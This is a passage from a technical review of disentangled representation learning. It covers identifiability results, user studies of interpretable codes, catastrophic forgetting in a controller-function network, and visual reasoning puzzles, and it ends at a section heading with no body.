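Two video frames rarely share factors exactly. Daylight fades slowly, people sway, and every factor may change slightly, so there may be no fixed k. Klindt and colleagues replaced the exact count with the sharply peaked distribution of changes they had measured in natural video. In their model, the factors' starting values are drawn independently from bell curves, and each factor then changes by an amount Δ with a probability density proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α), where α is below 2.

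They prove that if a model has the same λ and α and reproduces the distribution of pairs, it must recover the factors up to order and sign. The proof assumes that different scenes always produce different pictures. This guarantee is stronger than Locatello and colleagues' guarantee, which allows each coordinate to be stretched, but it requires the model to have exactly the right distribution of changes.

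The proof returns to the Gaussian rotation, which doesn't change the distribution of single frames but does alter the distribution of changes between them. If one factor changes by 5 and another stays fixed, both coordinates change by about 3.54 after a 45-degree rotation. With α = 2, the sum of |Δ|^α is 25 before and after, so the change is equally probable under both codes and the ambiguity remains. With α = 1, the sum rises from 5 to 7.07, and with α = 0.5, the value that best fitted the videos, it rises from 2.24 to 3.76. One-factor changes are therefore less probable under the rotated code than they are in the data.

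To test this, Klindt and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder called SlowVAE, with α = 1 because the mathematics is simpler. A version with α = 2 did much worse, as the theorem predicts. They compared SlowVAE with Ada-GVAE using the score D for the simple shapes and a mean correlation coefficient for outlines of pedestrians filmed from a car. That coefficient matches each factor with its own coordinate and averages the correlations, so a perfect code scores 100.

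| Pairs | Score | SlowVAE | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, random new values | D | 47.7 | 32.3 |
| Simple shapes, mostly small changes | D | 65.4 | 39.0 |
| Simple shapes, movements from YouTube videos | D | 18.9 | 21.8 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.05 seconds apart | Correlation | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| Pedestrian outlines, 0.15 seconds apart | Correlation | 79.6 | 67.6 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because Locatello and colleagues reported a median of 47.9 for Ada-GVAE in a very similar test. The third row is more worrying, since both methods scored worse with real movements, even when the shapes were simple. Klindt and colleagues suspect that the cause is the scoring, which handles categories and angles badly. The pedestrian results are more encouraging, but those pictures contain only an outline, and only its position and size were scored.

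### Scrolling a page, moving a ball

Both theorems assume that the factors are independent. This fails in real rooms, where people turn on lamps when it gets dark. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) drops the independence assumption. Its opening example resembles the light switch. Pressing an arrow key changes only a little of a program's state. In a text document, this scrolls the page and changes most of the pixels on the screen, while in the video game Space Invaders it moves one small sprite.

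They assume that each action shifts the factors by a fixed amount, whatever the scene. If z is the list of factors before the action, z + δₖ is the list after action k. The learner knows neither z nor δₖ. It guesses a shift δ′ₖ for each action and trains an encoder f to satisfy

f(x̃ₖ) = f(x) + δ′ₖ

where x and x̃ₖ are the pictures before and after. An encoder that always outputs zero would satisfy this if all the guesses were zero, so the guessed shifts must between them cover every direction in the code.

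Let a(z) be the learned code as a function of the true factors z. The equation becomes a(z + δₖ) = a(z) + δ′ₖ, so a fixed step in the factors always produces a fixed step in the code. Under some regularity conditions, this forces a(z) = Az + c, where the matrix A maps each δₖ to δ′ₖ. If every true shift and every guessed shift changes only one entry, and the shifts together cover all the directions, A must map each factor's axis to one coordinate's axis. It can therefore reorder and rescale the factors but can't mix them. The argument doesn't require the factors to be independent.

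In a test with pictures of two to four balls, where each action moved one ball along one axis, the mean correlation coefficient was between 0.975 and 0.994, where 1 is perfect. This agrees well with the theorem, but the setting was favourable because the learner was given the number of factors and the fact that each action changed one. The assumption that an action always shifts its factor by the same amount is also restrictive. An arrow key that scrolls a page satisfies it until the page reaches its end, and a dimmer satisfies it if each press brightens the lamp by the same amount. An ordinary light switch doesn't, because flipping it adds 1 when the lamp is off and subtracts 1 when it is on.

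### Sparse links instead of sparse changes

Ten balls rolling across a floor all change position in every frame, so many factors change at once. But each ball's next position depends only on its own position and velocity. Lachapelle and colleagues used this sparsity in the links between factors in their 2022 work on sparse mechanisms. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method as estimating a table Ê of the links between factors and adding the penalty ‖Ê‖₁, the sum of the absolute link strengths, to the training objective. Ahuja and colleagues note that the guarantee of Lachapelle and colleagues requires assumptions about the form of the factors' distribution and the pattern of links, along with extra observations such as the actions taken.

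More recent theorems apply sparsity to the links between the factors and what the learner observes. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) divides the factors into those that change and those that don't. It proves that both groups can be recovered factor by factor under its assumptions, with a penalty on the number of links in the learned model. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) requires the learned model to have no more links than the true one. Its guarantee applies to sets of factors, so it can offer partial recovery where full recovery isn't possible.

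Guarantees of this general kind don't yet translate into good results on complicated scenes. Li and colleagues used detailed synthetic scenes with known factors to test methods that constrain the distribution of the factors, not the number that change. The best mean correlation coefficient was 0.62 for images with seven factors and 0.36 for robot videos with 57. The best video model also had an R² of 0.92, which suggests that its code kept most of the information but didn't separate it. With the constraint held fixed, the mean correlation for videos ranged from 0.08 to 0.36 depending on the training task, so what the network has to predict also matters.

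### Factors that move together

If two factors always change together, no pair of images keeps one fixed while the other varies, and the 2020 theorem no longer applies. Ahuja and colleagues consider actions that each move a ball both sideways and vertically, in varying proportions. They show that the learner can still separate one ball from another, provided it knows which actions affect the same ball, but can't separate a ball's two coordinates. That may be harmless for a ball, whose coordinates naturally belong together. Recovering only the group is less useful when the factors are a lamp and a blind that somebody always adjusts together.

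Overlapping groups can help the learner isolate a single factor. If some actions move both coordinates of the first ball and others move the horizontal coordinates of both balls, the learner can isolate the first ball's horizontal position because it is the only factor in both groups. In the picture tests with actions that moved two coordinates at once, correlations were 0.71 to 0.87 when the actions covered a small selection of groups and 0.86 to 0.93 when they covered all possible groups.

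Even when recovery succeeds, the factors may not be the ones people would name. The soup can's plain code had position p and label angle θ, and the slip code replaced θ with s = p − Rθ. A third possible code is (s, θ). A slide changes only s, and a roll changes only θ. If every pair shows a slide or a roll, this is the only one of the three codes in which exactly one coordinate always changes. A learner that looks for one-coordinate changes will therefore learn s and θ. A robot hand needs the can's position, which it would then have to compute from both coordinates as s + Rθ.

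The choice of factors also matters when the camera moves. Ahuja and colleagues give the example of turning one's head, which shifts every object in view, but only horizontally. A turn changes ten coordinates if the code lists where each of ten objects appears in the picture, but only one if it lists the camera's direction and each object's place in the room. Sparse change favours the second code, but the picture must contain enough information to compute it. Against a blank background, turning the camera left looks the same as moving all ten objects right, so different scenes give the same picture and the theorems' assumption of invertibility fails. Visible walls would remove this ambiguity, but the assumption can also fail when objects hide one another.

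Driving footage is hard for the same reason. Ada-GVAE's threshold relies on some factors staying the same, but as the car moves forward, the outlines of pedestrians shift and grow together. Klindt and colleagues don't need any factor to stay exactly fixed, but their theorem assumes that position and size change independently, which their own measurements contradict. When they removed such dependencies from the data, disentanglement didn't clearly improve or worsen, so violating this assumption may matter less in practice than in the proof.

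## Do people understand disentangled features better?

A code can recover the true factors behind the data and still mean nothing to the person reading it. The soup can's slip is a true factor, but few people would describe a can by its slip.

Whitney argues that disentangled codes usually are easier to understand. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A code is interpretable if a person can predict how a change in the world would alter the code, and how a change in the code would alter the world.
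2. In familiar domains such as sight and hearing, people think in terms of separate causes.
3. A disentangled code separates causes too.
4. So in those domains, the code should match the way people already think, and they should be able to make both kinds of prediction.

Most people can picture turning a chair by 90 degrees in a graphics program. But Whitney says it is practically impossible to picture the effect of changing one coordinate in an ordinary autoencoder's representation.

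The claim about how people think is a psychological assumption, and Whitney cites no experiments to support it. Sparse change alone is not enough to establish the claim about disentangled codes, as we saw in the packed-number example. Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if the code separates the same causes that people do.

### Naming, checking and changing one thing

A more practical argument for disentangled features applies regardless of how people think. If a coordinate has only one meaning, people can name it, check the name by varying that one property, and change the coordinate without affecting anything else.

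None of this is possible with the rotated code for the imaginary room. Its first coordinate is u = (s + b)/√2, where s is the state of the lamp's switch and b is the position of the blind. A value of 0.71 can mean that the lamp is on and the blind closed, or that the lamp is off and the blind open by one notch, so neither "lamp" nor "blind" is the right name. Raising u by 0.71 while holding v fixed raises both s and b by one half, which would put the lamp half on and the blind between two notches. In a more realistic example from *GANSlider* (2022), a study of how people control image generators, one coordinate of a face generator changes both hairstyle and skin tone.

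Whitney mentions two people who would benefit from clear coordinates. A doctor planning a treatment needs to reason about the factors in a diagnostic model, and a programmer can hardly debug a system without understanding what it is doing. Neither strictly needs one coordinate per factor, since a tool could change several coordinates together, but somebody would first have to find the right combination.

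### Arabic names and stock prices

Whitney limits his argument to data that resemble human experience, and gives two examples where it fails. The first is a set of videos in which every object changes hue each frame by an amount proportional to the number of letters in its Arabic name. At two degrees per letter, doors and balls, whose Arabic names have three letters, would shift by 6 degrees per frame, and lamps, for which one Arabic word has five, would shift by 10. Whitney says that the most disentangled code would match this rule perfectly, but that people would find a table of English names and rates of colour change easier to understand.

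Counting changes doesn't favour the Arabic rule over the table. Suppose nothing moves, and a code contains a clock, plus a starting hue and a rate for each object. Only the clock changes between frames, whether the code records a door's rate as "three letters" or as "6 degrees". The Arabic rule is better only by Whitney's stronger standard, that the best code is a model of the true process.

The example shows that a code's usefulness depends on the reader. Someone who knows both Arabic and the rule can predict the colour change of an object that isn't in the table, so the letter count may be the more useful code for them.

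Whitney's other example is about stock prices. The best coordinate for predicting them might be a blend of public opinion, consumer confidence and the expected chance that the US central bank will raise interest rates. People would find three separate coordinates easier to understand. With made-up weights, the blend might be

m = 0.5 × opinion + 0.3 × confidence − 0.2 × expected rate rise

m rises by 1.5 if opinion rises by 3 or if confidence rises by 5. If prices depend only on m, an encoder given only prices can't tell these events apart. But if the dataset also includes newspapers and consumer surveys, the causes become distinguishable, and by Whitney's own condition a maximally disentangled code should separate them. The example therefore works best for a dataset that doesn't distinguish the causes.

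In both cases, the data determine which code is disentangled, but whether a person can understand it depends on what they know. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) makes the same point about medicine. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, but most patients don't know what the word means.

### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

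Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people can use disentangled codes. Participants saw a target picture next to one that a model had generated from a code. They had to make the two match by changing the code's coordinates, each of which had a slider, or buttons if it took only a few values. The generated picture updated with each change, and participants could skip a target after trying for a set time.

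One dataset was dSprites, the hearts, ovals and squares from the β-VAE experiments. Another consisted of curves, each the sum of a straight line and a wave:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online tried to match five targets with each of three models. Every model had five coordinates, and a match required 90% agreement.

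| Dataset | Model | Disentanglement score D | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Ordinary autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Ordinary autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

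People matched far more targets with the true factors than with the ordinary autoencoder, and this difference passed a very strict statistical test on both datasets. The variational autoencoder fell between the two, but its position is less certain.

Ross and colleagues also asked a few students to think aloud. One of them worked out all five true factors of the shapes on the first target. With the variational autoencoder, the same student was confused by two sliders that moved the object diagonally. These sliders resembled the grid-world code that records x + y and x − y.

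When participants understood the sliders, they could set them in a single pass. When they didn't, they tended to experiment, often moving one slider at a time and watching the agreement score. Separate factors probably make this experimenting easier too, because the best setting for one slider then depends less on the others. A program that adjusted the sliders the same way, with no understanding of them, would have been a useful comparison.

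Ross and colleagues discuss a similar concern, that some models may be easier only because they can draw fewer pictures, which leaves less to search through. They point out that the true-factor model for curves could draw every curve exactly and still gave the best results.

They then tested five models on handwritten digits, a real dataset with no known list of factors. Fifteen people tried seven targets with each model, and a match required 75% agreement. They matched 38% of the targets with an ordinary autoencoder, 40% with a variational autoencoder, 51% with InfoGAN and 62% with β-TCVAE, a variational autoencoder that penalises statistical dependence between coordinates. The best result was 73%, for a version of β-TCVAE that was trained with the digits' labels and had a separate button for each digit.

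The names people gave the sliders are better evidence of understanding than the success rates. In a think-aloud study, only two of ten students could name any of the ordinary autoencoder's sliders, while all ten could name at least one in the β-TCVAE models. Several participants also independently chose similar names for the labelled model's sliders, such as "rotate" and "LR Skew". Names for the unlabelled β-TCVAE's sliders were less consistent and included "3-5-6" and "3-5-blob", which suggests that one slider mixed the digit's identity with its style.

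The labelled model's lead over the unlabelled one comes partly from supervision. Its designers gave participants a category they already knew, and every student in the think-aloud study commented on being able to choose the number.

The published results probably understate the gap between the best and worst models, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who did not match any digits. With ten coordinates, this left 88% of the people who tried the labelled model, and they matched 71% of the targets. It left only 42% of those who tried the ordinary autoencoder, and they matched 35%.

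### Where separation did not help

More disentanglement didn't always make the task feel easier. For curves, people found the variational autoencoder about as easy as the true factors, although its D was only 0.40. For digits, the variational autoencoder barely improved on the ordinary autoencoder, and people rated it slightly harder.

Even good coordinates become harder to understand when there are many of them. The students rated their understanding of the labelled digit model 3.6 out of 5 when it had five coordinates, and a second group rated theirs 2.4 when it had ten. Ross and colleagues suggest that a code with 100 coordinates may be inherently uninterpretable because working memory is limited, unless people need to consider only a few at a time, which sparse activation might allow.

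The slider task mostly tests whether people can tell what a change in the code does to the picture. Ross and colleagues also tested the reverse, showing participants a picture and asking whether one coordinate was low, medium or high, with example pictures to guide them. For shapes, participants were right 75% of the time with the true factors and 61% with the ordinary autoencoder. For curves, they did better with the ordinary autoencoder, at 81% compared with 65% for the true factors. Neither difference passed the strict test.

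This doesn't mean that people understood the autoencoder's curves better. The students said they had matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinates meant. This was sometimes easy because the autoencoder's examples of high and low values were so uniform. The true factors, however, included angles that wrap around. A wave with a phase near 0 looks almost the same as one with a phase near 2π, although one counts as low and the other as high. On questions about rotation and phase, accuracy fell to about one in three, no better than guessing. For curves, participants were equally confident with both models, so their confidence doesn't show which model they understood better.

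### Features in larger vision networks

Networks used in practice can have thousands of features and no list of true factors to compare them with. Most studies of such networks test only whether people can recognise what a single feature responds to.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared individual neurons with directions that combine several neurons, in two image classifiers. It found the directions by approximating a table of neuron activations A by a product ZDᵀ with no negative entries. Each column of D is a direction, and each row of Z records how strongly the directions are present at one data point. Z tends to be sparse.

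In each trial, participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature and nine contrasting pictures, then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine. Across three experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses, people recognised the common pattern more reliably for the learned directions than for the neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This supports the practical argument that a feature with one meaning is easier to identify, but it doesn't show that people can predict how the whole code changes when something in the world changes.

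Two-choice tests also allow guessing by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test of single neurons but replaced the strongly activating pictures with almost uninformative ones. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60% for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently because they could still rule out a picture that resembled the contrasting examples.

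In the 2026 study, 377 participants therefore clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new picture, or described the feature in words. Their 13,400 responses covered features from sparse autoencoders trained on six networks. On the clicking task, where random clicks would score about 50, the features of a network trained on labelled pictures scored 86. Those of DINOv2, a similar-sized network trained without labels, scored 71. All the features had sparse activation, so sparse activation alone doesn't determine how well people understand them. DINOv2's features also received the most confident descriptions, although independent participants agreed about them least.

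Colin and colleagues found that people did better with networks whose features respond in small, well-defined regions, and with networks that group things into broad categories as people do. The networks' accuracy at classifying pictures didn't predict how well people did. With only six networks, these correlations are suggestive at best. The clicking task also favours local features by design. A coordinate for whether a lamp is on would be easy to understand, but it concerns the whole picture, so people would have no particular place to click.

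Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, tested whether rotating a code can make it more readable. Their method, CEDAR, takes the code z of a network trained on pictures and text and searches for a rotation U that allows z to be rebuilt accurately from the k largest coordinates of U(z − b), where b is the average code. A rotation loses no information and adds no coordinates. If the network's coordinates mix properties as u and v mix the lamp and the blind, the right rotation could separate those properties.

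In two user studies, participants compared words that CEDAR and a sparse autoencoder had produced for the same pictures, and preferred CEDAR's overall. When they selected the relevant words from a mixed list, they usually chose at most one of the sparse autoencoder's three, and were more likely to choose two or three of CEDAR's. These results are evidence that CEDAR's words suited the pictures. They don't isolate the effect of the rotation, because the two methods also differ in other ways, and the studies didn't test whether people could predict the effect of changing a coordinate.

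### Matching a person's concepts

Marconato and colleagues argue that separation alone does not make a representation interpretable. They imagine a person who has one knob for each concept that person understands, and who watches the machine's coordinates while turning the knobs. The person can give a coordinate the same name as a knob if turning the knob changes the coordinate in a way the person can follow.

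In the simplest case, they call a code aligned with the person's concepts if it meets two conditions:

- Each coordinate that the person has to read depends on only one of their concepts, apart from noise.
- As that concept increases, the coordinate on average always rises or always falls.

They prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement under a definition based on interventions. A code can satisfy this condition and still fail the second. Suppose that in the imaginary room, the coordinate for the ball's ten positions, from left to right, took the values 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. The coordinate would depend only on the ball's position, and moving the ball would change no other coordinate. But one step to the right would sometimes raise the coordinate by 3 and sometimes lower it by 7, so a person would struggle to predict the coordinate from the position or the position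 from the coordinate. The face network by Kulkarni and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because its azimuth coordinate jumped where the face looked straight ahead.

As in the symmetry definition, Marconato and colleagues allow a group of coordinates to jointly represent something like position, as long as the person can follow how the group changes. They expect the changes to be harder to follow when a group mixes unrelated things, such as the shape of a nose and the colour of the sky.

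The properties people have concepts for also affect one another. Anyone who has seen glowing metal knows that heating it can change its colour. They would therefore expect a code's colour coordinate to change when the metal heats up, even though one event then changes both the temperature and the colour coordinate. This is a problem for the assumption that people think only in separate causes, since they also think about how the causes are connected.

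The true factors also may not be the concepts that people use. The biological processes that ripen an apple partly determine how it looks, but most people judge ripeness by redness. Marconato and colleagues conclude that a code should match the vocabulary of the person who will use it. The match doesn't have to be perfect, because people communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what words mean, and it only needs to cover the concepts that appear in the explanations. Even a perfect match can't help someone who is distracted or overwhelmed by too much information.

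### The price of a label

One argument for disentanglement is that it makes a code easier to match to a person's concepts, since each coordinate then needs only a label. Marconato and colleagues estimate the difference for yes-or-no concepts. If a code mixes ℓ concepts in an arbitrary way, matching it to a person's concepts may take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, while about ℓ are enough if the code is already aligned. For ten concepts, that is up to 1,024 examples compared with about ten.

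The imaginary room gives a more mixed picture. Suppose a person knows what kind of code the room has, but not which values stand for which settings, and can ask for labelled pictures:

| Code for the room | Labelled pictures needed |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary serial number for each of the 80 states | 79 |
| Separate coordinates, with each one's values in shuffled order | 9 |
| Three coordinates that are fixed weighted sums of switch, blind and ball | 3 |
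| Separate coordinates in order | 1 |

With the serial numbers, the person needs a picture of every state but one, which they can work out by elimination. With separate but shuffled coordinates, nine pictures are enough, because they can cover nine of the ball's ten places and, at the same time, enough settings of the blind and the lamp. If the values are in order, one picture with everything at its highest setting shows which way each coordinate runs.

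A disentangled code is much easier to understand than an arbitrary one. But the weighted sums, though entangled, need fewer labels than the shuffled coordinates, because three well-chosen pictures determine all the weights. The number of labels needed therefore depends on how complicated the relationship is between the code and the person's concepts, and mixing is only one kind of complication. Once the weights are known, a program can convert the sums into separate coordinates for the person to read.

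CEDAR reduces the work of labelling further by automatically giving each coordinate the word whose code points in the most similar direction. One coordinate received the word "lure", but the pictures that activate it most include caught fish and anglers with their equipment, so "fishing" would probably be a better name. People can also separate features by hand, as participants did with directions such as age and gender in a user study of *GANravel* (2023), a tool for editing generated images.

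A label that seems right can fail on unfamiliar data. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that learns coordinates for shape and size, with supervision, from pictures in which the object is always in the centre. When the object later appears near a corner, those coordinates can reveal which corner, even though they shouldn't encode position. Someone who had checked the "size" label only on the original pictures wouldn't have noticed the problem.

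Sometimes factors can't be labeled separately because they always change together in the data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what interpretability research can claim, give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic change together, even though the distinction seems natural to a reader.

Conversely, a network can separate things that people have no words for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that people may need to invent new words, and cite evidence that chess grandmasters improved with the help of concepts extracted from a machine.

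## Reuse: separate functions, visual puzzles and unseen combinations

A program that learns a new task from an existing code doesn't need names for the coordinates. It does need to get at the right information, and Whitney argues that entangled representations make this difficult. The argument for reuse has four steps:

1. A new task usually depends on only a few of the factors in the data.
2. In a factorised code, those factors occupy a few coordinates.
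3. A learner can use those coordinates and ignore the rest, so it should need fewer examples and should cope when the other factors change.
4. If the learner has to adjust the representation itself, it can adjust the part its task uses and leave the rest intact for other tasks.

The imaginary room illustrates the third step. Suppose a program must learn to tell whether the lamp is on from labelled pictures that all show the blind closed. From the code (s, b, p), it can learn the rule "on if s = 1", which still works when the blind is open. In the rotated code, u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2 are both 0.71 in these pictures when the lamp is on and both 0 when it is off. The program may learn the rule "on if u is above 0.35". If the blind is then opened by one notch with the lamp off, u is 0.71 and the program wrongly reports that the lamp is on.

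Some learners would avoid this mistake. A linear classifier that starts with zero weights will give u and v equal weight because they are identical in its training pictures, so it will rely on u + v, which depends only on the lamp. A decision tree tests one coordinate at a time, so it can't test this sum directly and would still make the mistake. The benefit of a factorised code therefore depends partly on the learner.

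Whitney defines "reusable" differently, calling a representation reusable if it contains the information needed for many tasks in the same domain. His example is a room that may have a dog in it. A single bit can record whether there is a dog, but it is useless for other questions. A short list of facts (whether there is an animal, whether it is furry, its size and its colour) is probably enough to identify a dog, and also helps with gorillas and whales. The list can't help anyone find the couch, but a three-dimensional model of the room made of small cubes can.

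By this definition the model made of cubes is the most reusable, although it is far from disentangled, since moving the couch changes many cubes. The packed number from the imaginary room would also count as reusable. The definition leaves out how hard the information is to extract, which is mostly what the argument for disentangling is about.

### Choosing one function at a time

Whitney tested the fourth step with a network that separates computations rather than factors. An ordinary network runs its whole computation on every input, for every task. If it has learned two tasks and then trains on only one, training changes all its weights by similar amounts, including those used for the other task. Its performance on the other task gets worse, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

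His controller-function network contains several one-layer networks, which he calls functions, and a controller. For each input, the controller assigns every function a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Every function processes the input, and the network outputs the weighted sum

Out = Σᵢ Cᵢ(x) fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ(x) is the output of function i and Cᵢ(x) is its weight. During training, the correction to function i is also proportional to Cᵢ(x). A function with a weight near zero therefore hardly changes, and can't forget what it has learned. The design builds on the "mixture of experts", an architecture from 1991.

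This protection works only if the controller makes clear choices. A network that has to pick a single function from the start is hard to train, because the functions don't yet differ in any useful way. A network that blends all the functions learns quickly, but it ends up using all of them for everything. Whitney starts with the blend and gradually forces a choice, by adding noise εᵢ to each weight wᵢ and then raising the result to a power γ that grows during training:

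wᵢ′ = (wᵢ + εᵢ)^γ / Σⱼ (wⱼ + εⱼ)^γ

Suppose the controller outputs [0.5, 0.5] to use two functions equally. Noise might turn this into [0.49, 0.51]. The second weight is only 1.04 times the first, but at γ = 100 the ratio becomes about 55, and the weights become [0.018, 0.982]. With slightly different noise, they would be [0.982, 0.018]. The result is an almost random choice between the functions instead of an even blend, and the controller can make it predictable only by favouring one function by much more than the noise.

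Without the noise, raising the weights to a power wouldn't stop the controller from blending. At γ = 100, it could output [0.502, 0.498], which the power would turn into about [0.7, 0.3]. Noise of 0.01 swamps the small difference between 0.502 and 0.498.

### Eight functions and a forgetting test

Whitney trained the network to compute eight functions of a list of numbers. For the list 1 to 8, they give these results:

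| Function | Output |
|---|---|
| Move every number one place right, and the last to the front | 8 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 |
| Do the same within the first half only | 4 1 2 3 5 6 7 8 |
| Add the second half to the first | 6 8 10 12 5 6 7 8 |
| Swap the two halves | 5 6 7 8 1 2 3 4 |
| Swap the first two numbers | 2 1 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Set everything to zero | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Set the first half to zero | 0 0 0 0 5 6 7 8 |
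| Add 1 to every number | 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 |

The experiments used lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1. These lists don't indicate which function to apply, so the controller also received a label for the function. The one-layer networks didn't receive the label.

To measure how close the controller came to choosing a single network, Whitney used the length of the weight vector, √(Σ wᵢ²), which he calls independence. It is √(8 × (1/8)²) ≈ 0.35 when all eight weights are equal, and 1.0 when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. With noise and sharpening, the controller's choices became completely binary, and each of the eight functions had its own one-layer network. A controller that always chose the same one-layer network would also score 1.0, but its outputs would be wrong, because nothing in that network's input shows which function to compute.

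Whitney also trained the same architecture without noise and sharpening. This version produced the same outputs, but its internals were highly entangled. For example, a controller can add 1 to every number by giving a weight of one half to a network that adds 2 and one half to a network that changes nothing, even though neither network adds 1 itself. Accurate outputs are therefore not evidence that a network has separated its functions.

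For the forgetting test, he trained a controller-function network and an ordinary feedforward network on all eight functions, then continued training each on just one. The feedforward network's error on the other seven grew steadily. The controller-function network showed practically no forgetting, although it had only 2,176 parameters compared with the feedforward network's 13,013.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because the controller is given a label for the function it should compute. Someone could give each label its own one-layer network. Eight of these would need 888 parameters (100 weights, 10 offsets and one activation setting each), and training one would not change the others. The controller-function network did learn the assignment on its own, but it didn't have to discover from the data that there were separate tasks.

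The test also lacks a comparison with the entangled version of the same architecture, which would have shown whether clear choices prevented the forgetting or whether the label and the controller were enough. Since every function had its own one-layer network, the test shows that tasks can be learned without interfering with each other, but not that what is learned for one task can be reused for another. Whitney suggests running the network for several steps to combine simple functions into complex ones, but left this for future work.

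### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more vivid example of networks with identical outputs but different internals. Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Plotting a neuron's activity at every position therefore gives an image of everything that neuron computes.

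One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation from 15 images. Kumar and colleagues gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent until it drew the same skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at its output layer.

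They call the trained network's representation fractured because it draws the two sides of the skull through separate computations when one could draw both. They call it entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. The difference matters when someone wants to change the skull slightly. In the bred network, changing one weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any single weight distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning.

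Reviewers had objected to Kulkarni and colleagues' face network that a useful control may involve many coordinates. Kumar and colleagues anticipated the same objection, so they also changed the weights in random directions. The bred skull still varied in meaningful ways, and the trained one still didn't.

Their evidence comes from only three pictures, though, and breeding probably favours networks that respond well to small changes, because visitors choose among slightly altered copies. The skull proves that a much better organised network can produce the same output, but we can't infer from it how often ordinary training produces a poorly organised one, or how much poor organisation matters in a large network.

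Kumar and colleagues suspect that it does matter. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 all three times when asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This could mean that GPT-3 had not learned a single method of adding that it reused for different objects. The evidence is thin, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models, although they think the fractures may remain.

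*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem in causal terms, pointing out that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ under interventions. Testing whether a code is reusable therefore requires changing something, such as the task, the amount of training or the kind of data.

### Visual puzzles

*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) reports a large experiment with a different task, solving puzzles like those in IQ tests. Each puzzle has a three-by-three grid of pictures, with the last one missing, and six possible answers. Between one and three factors stay constant along each row. For example, the objects may all be red in the first row and blue in the second. If the first two pictures in the third row show green objects, the answer must show a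 green object too.

They first trained 360 autoencoders on single pictures, without labels. Half of the autoencoders saw a version of the simple shapes in dSprites, and the other half saw objects in a coloured room. The team then trained ten puzzle solvers on the codes from each autoencoder, or 3,600 in all. A solver scores a possible answer by comparing pictures two at a time:

score = f(Σ g(eᵢ, eⱼ))

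Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the codes of two pictures, each either one of the eight in the grid or the possible answer, and f and g are small learned networks. A factorised code should make the comparison easier, because g needs to compare only the colour coordinates to check whether two objects have the same colour. In an entangled code, the same check may involve every coordinate.

More disentangled codes led to better solvers early in training, up to about 20,000 steps. By 100,000 steps the strong correlation had disappeared, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error predicted success better than disentanglement did. In the first set of tests, average accuracy reached about 80% for the shapes and 90% for the coloured room, where guessing would give 17%. So the solvers eventually learned to use entangled codes, as long as the codes contained the necessary information.

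Even the early results came after many puzzles, since each step used 32 new ones and 20,000 steps amount to 640,000. Disentanglement made learning faster, but this experiment doesn't show that it lets a program learn such puzzles from a handful of examples.

The type of disentanglement also mattered. Scores that mostly measure modularity (no more than one factor per coordinate) best predicted early success. Scores that measure whether each factor stays in a single coordinate were much weaker predictors. This makes changing few coordinates seem less important for reuse, since a code that spreads position over two coordinates changes more of them but may be just as easy to use.

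The 2018 study of 12,000 models found no evidence that disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed to predict individual factors, a simpler task. Van Steenkiste and colleagues regard the two results as complementary. Entanglement may hinder a learner more when it has to compare many pictures than when it has to read one factor from one picture.

In 2020, Locatello and colleagues repeated the puzzle experiment on the coloured room, using encoders trained on pairs of pictures. The reconstruction error on the pairs had already helped the team pick disentangled encoders without labels. It also predicted which encoders would lead to better solvers, but again only when the solvers had seen relatively few puzzles.

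The puzzles can also help with disentangling, because a row that keeps one factor constant provides the same kind of information as a pair of pictures that share a factor. *DAReN* (2021) trains an encoder and a puzzle solver together, and reports better puzzle results and disentanglement scores than earlier methods.

### Learning shapes from red objects

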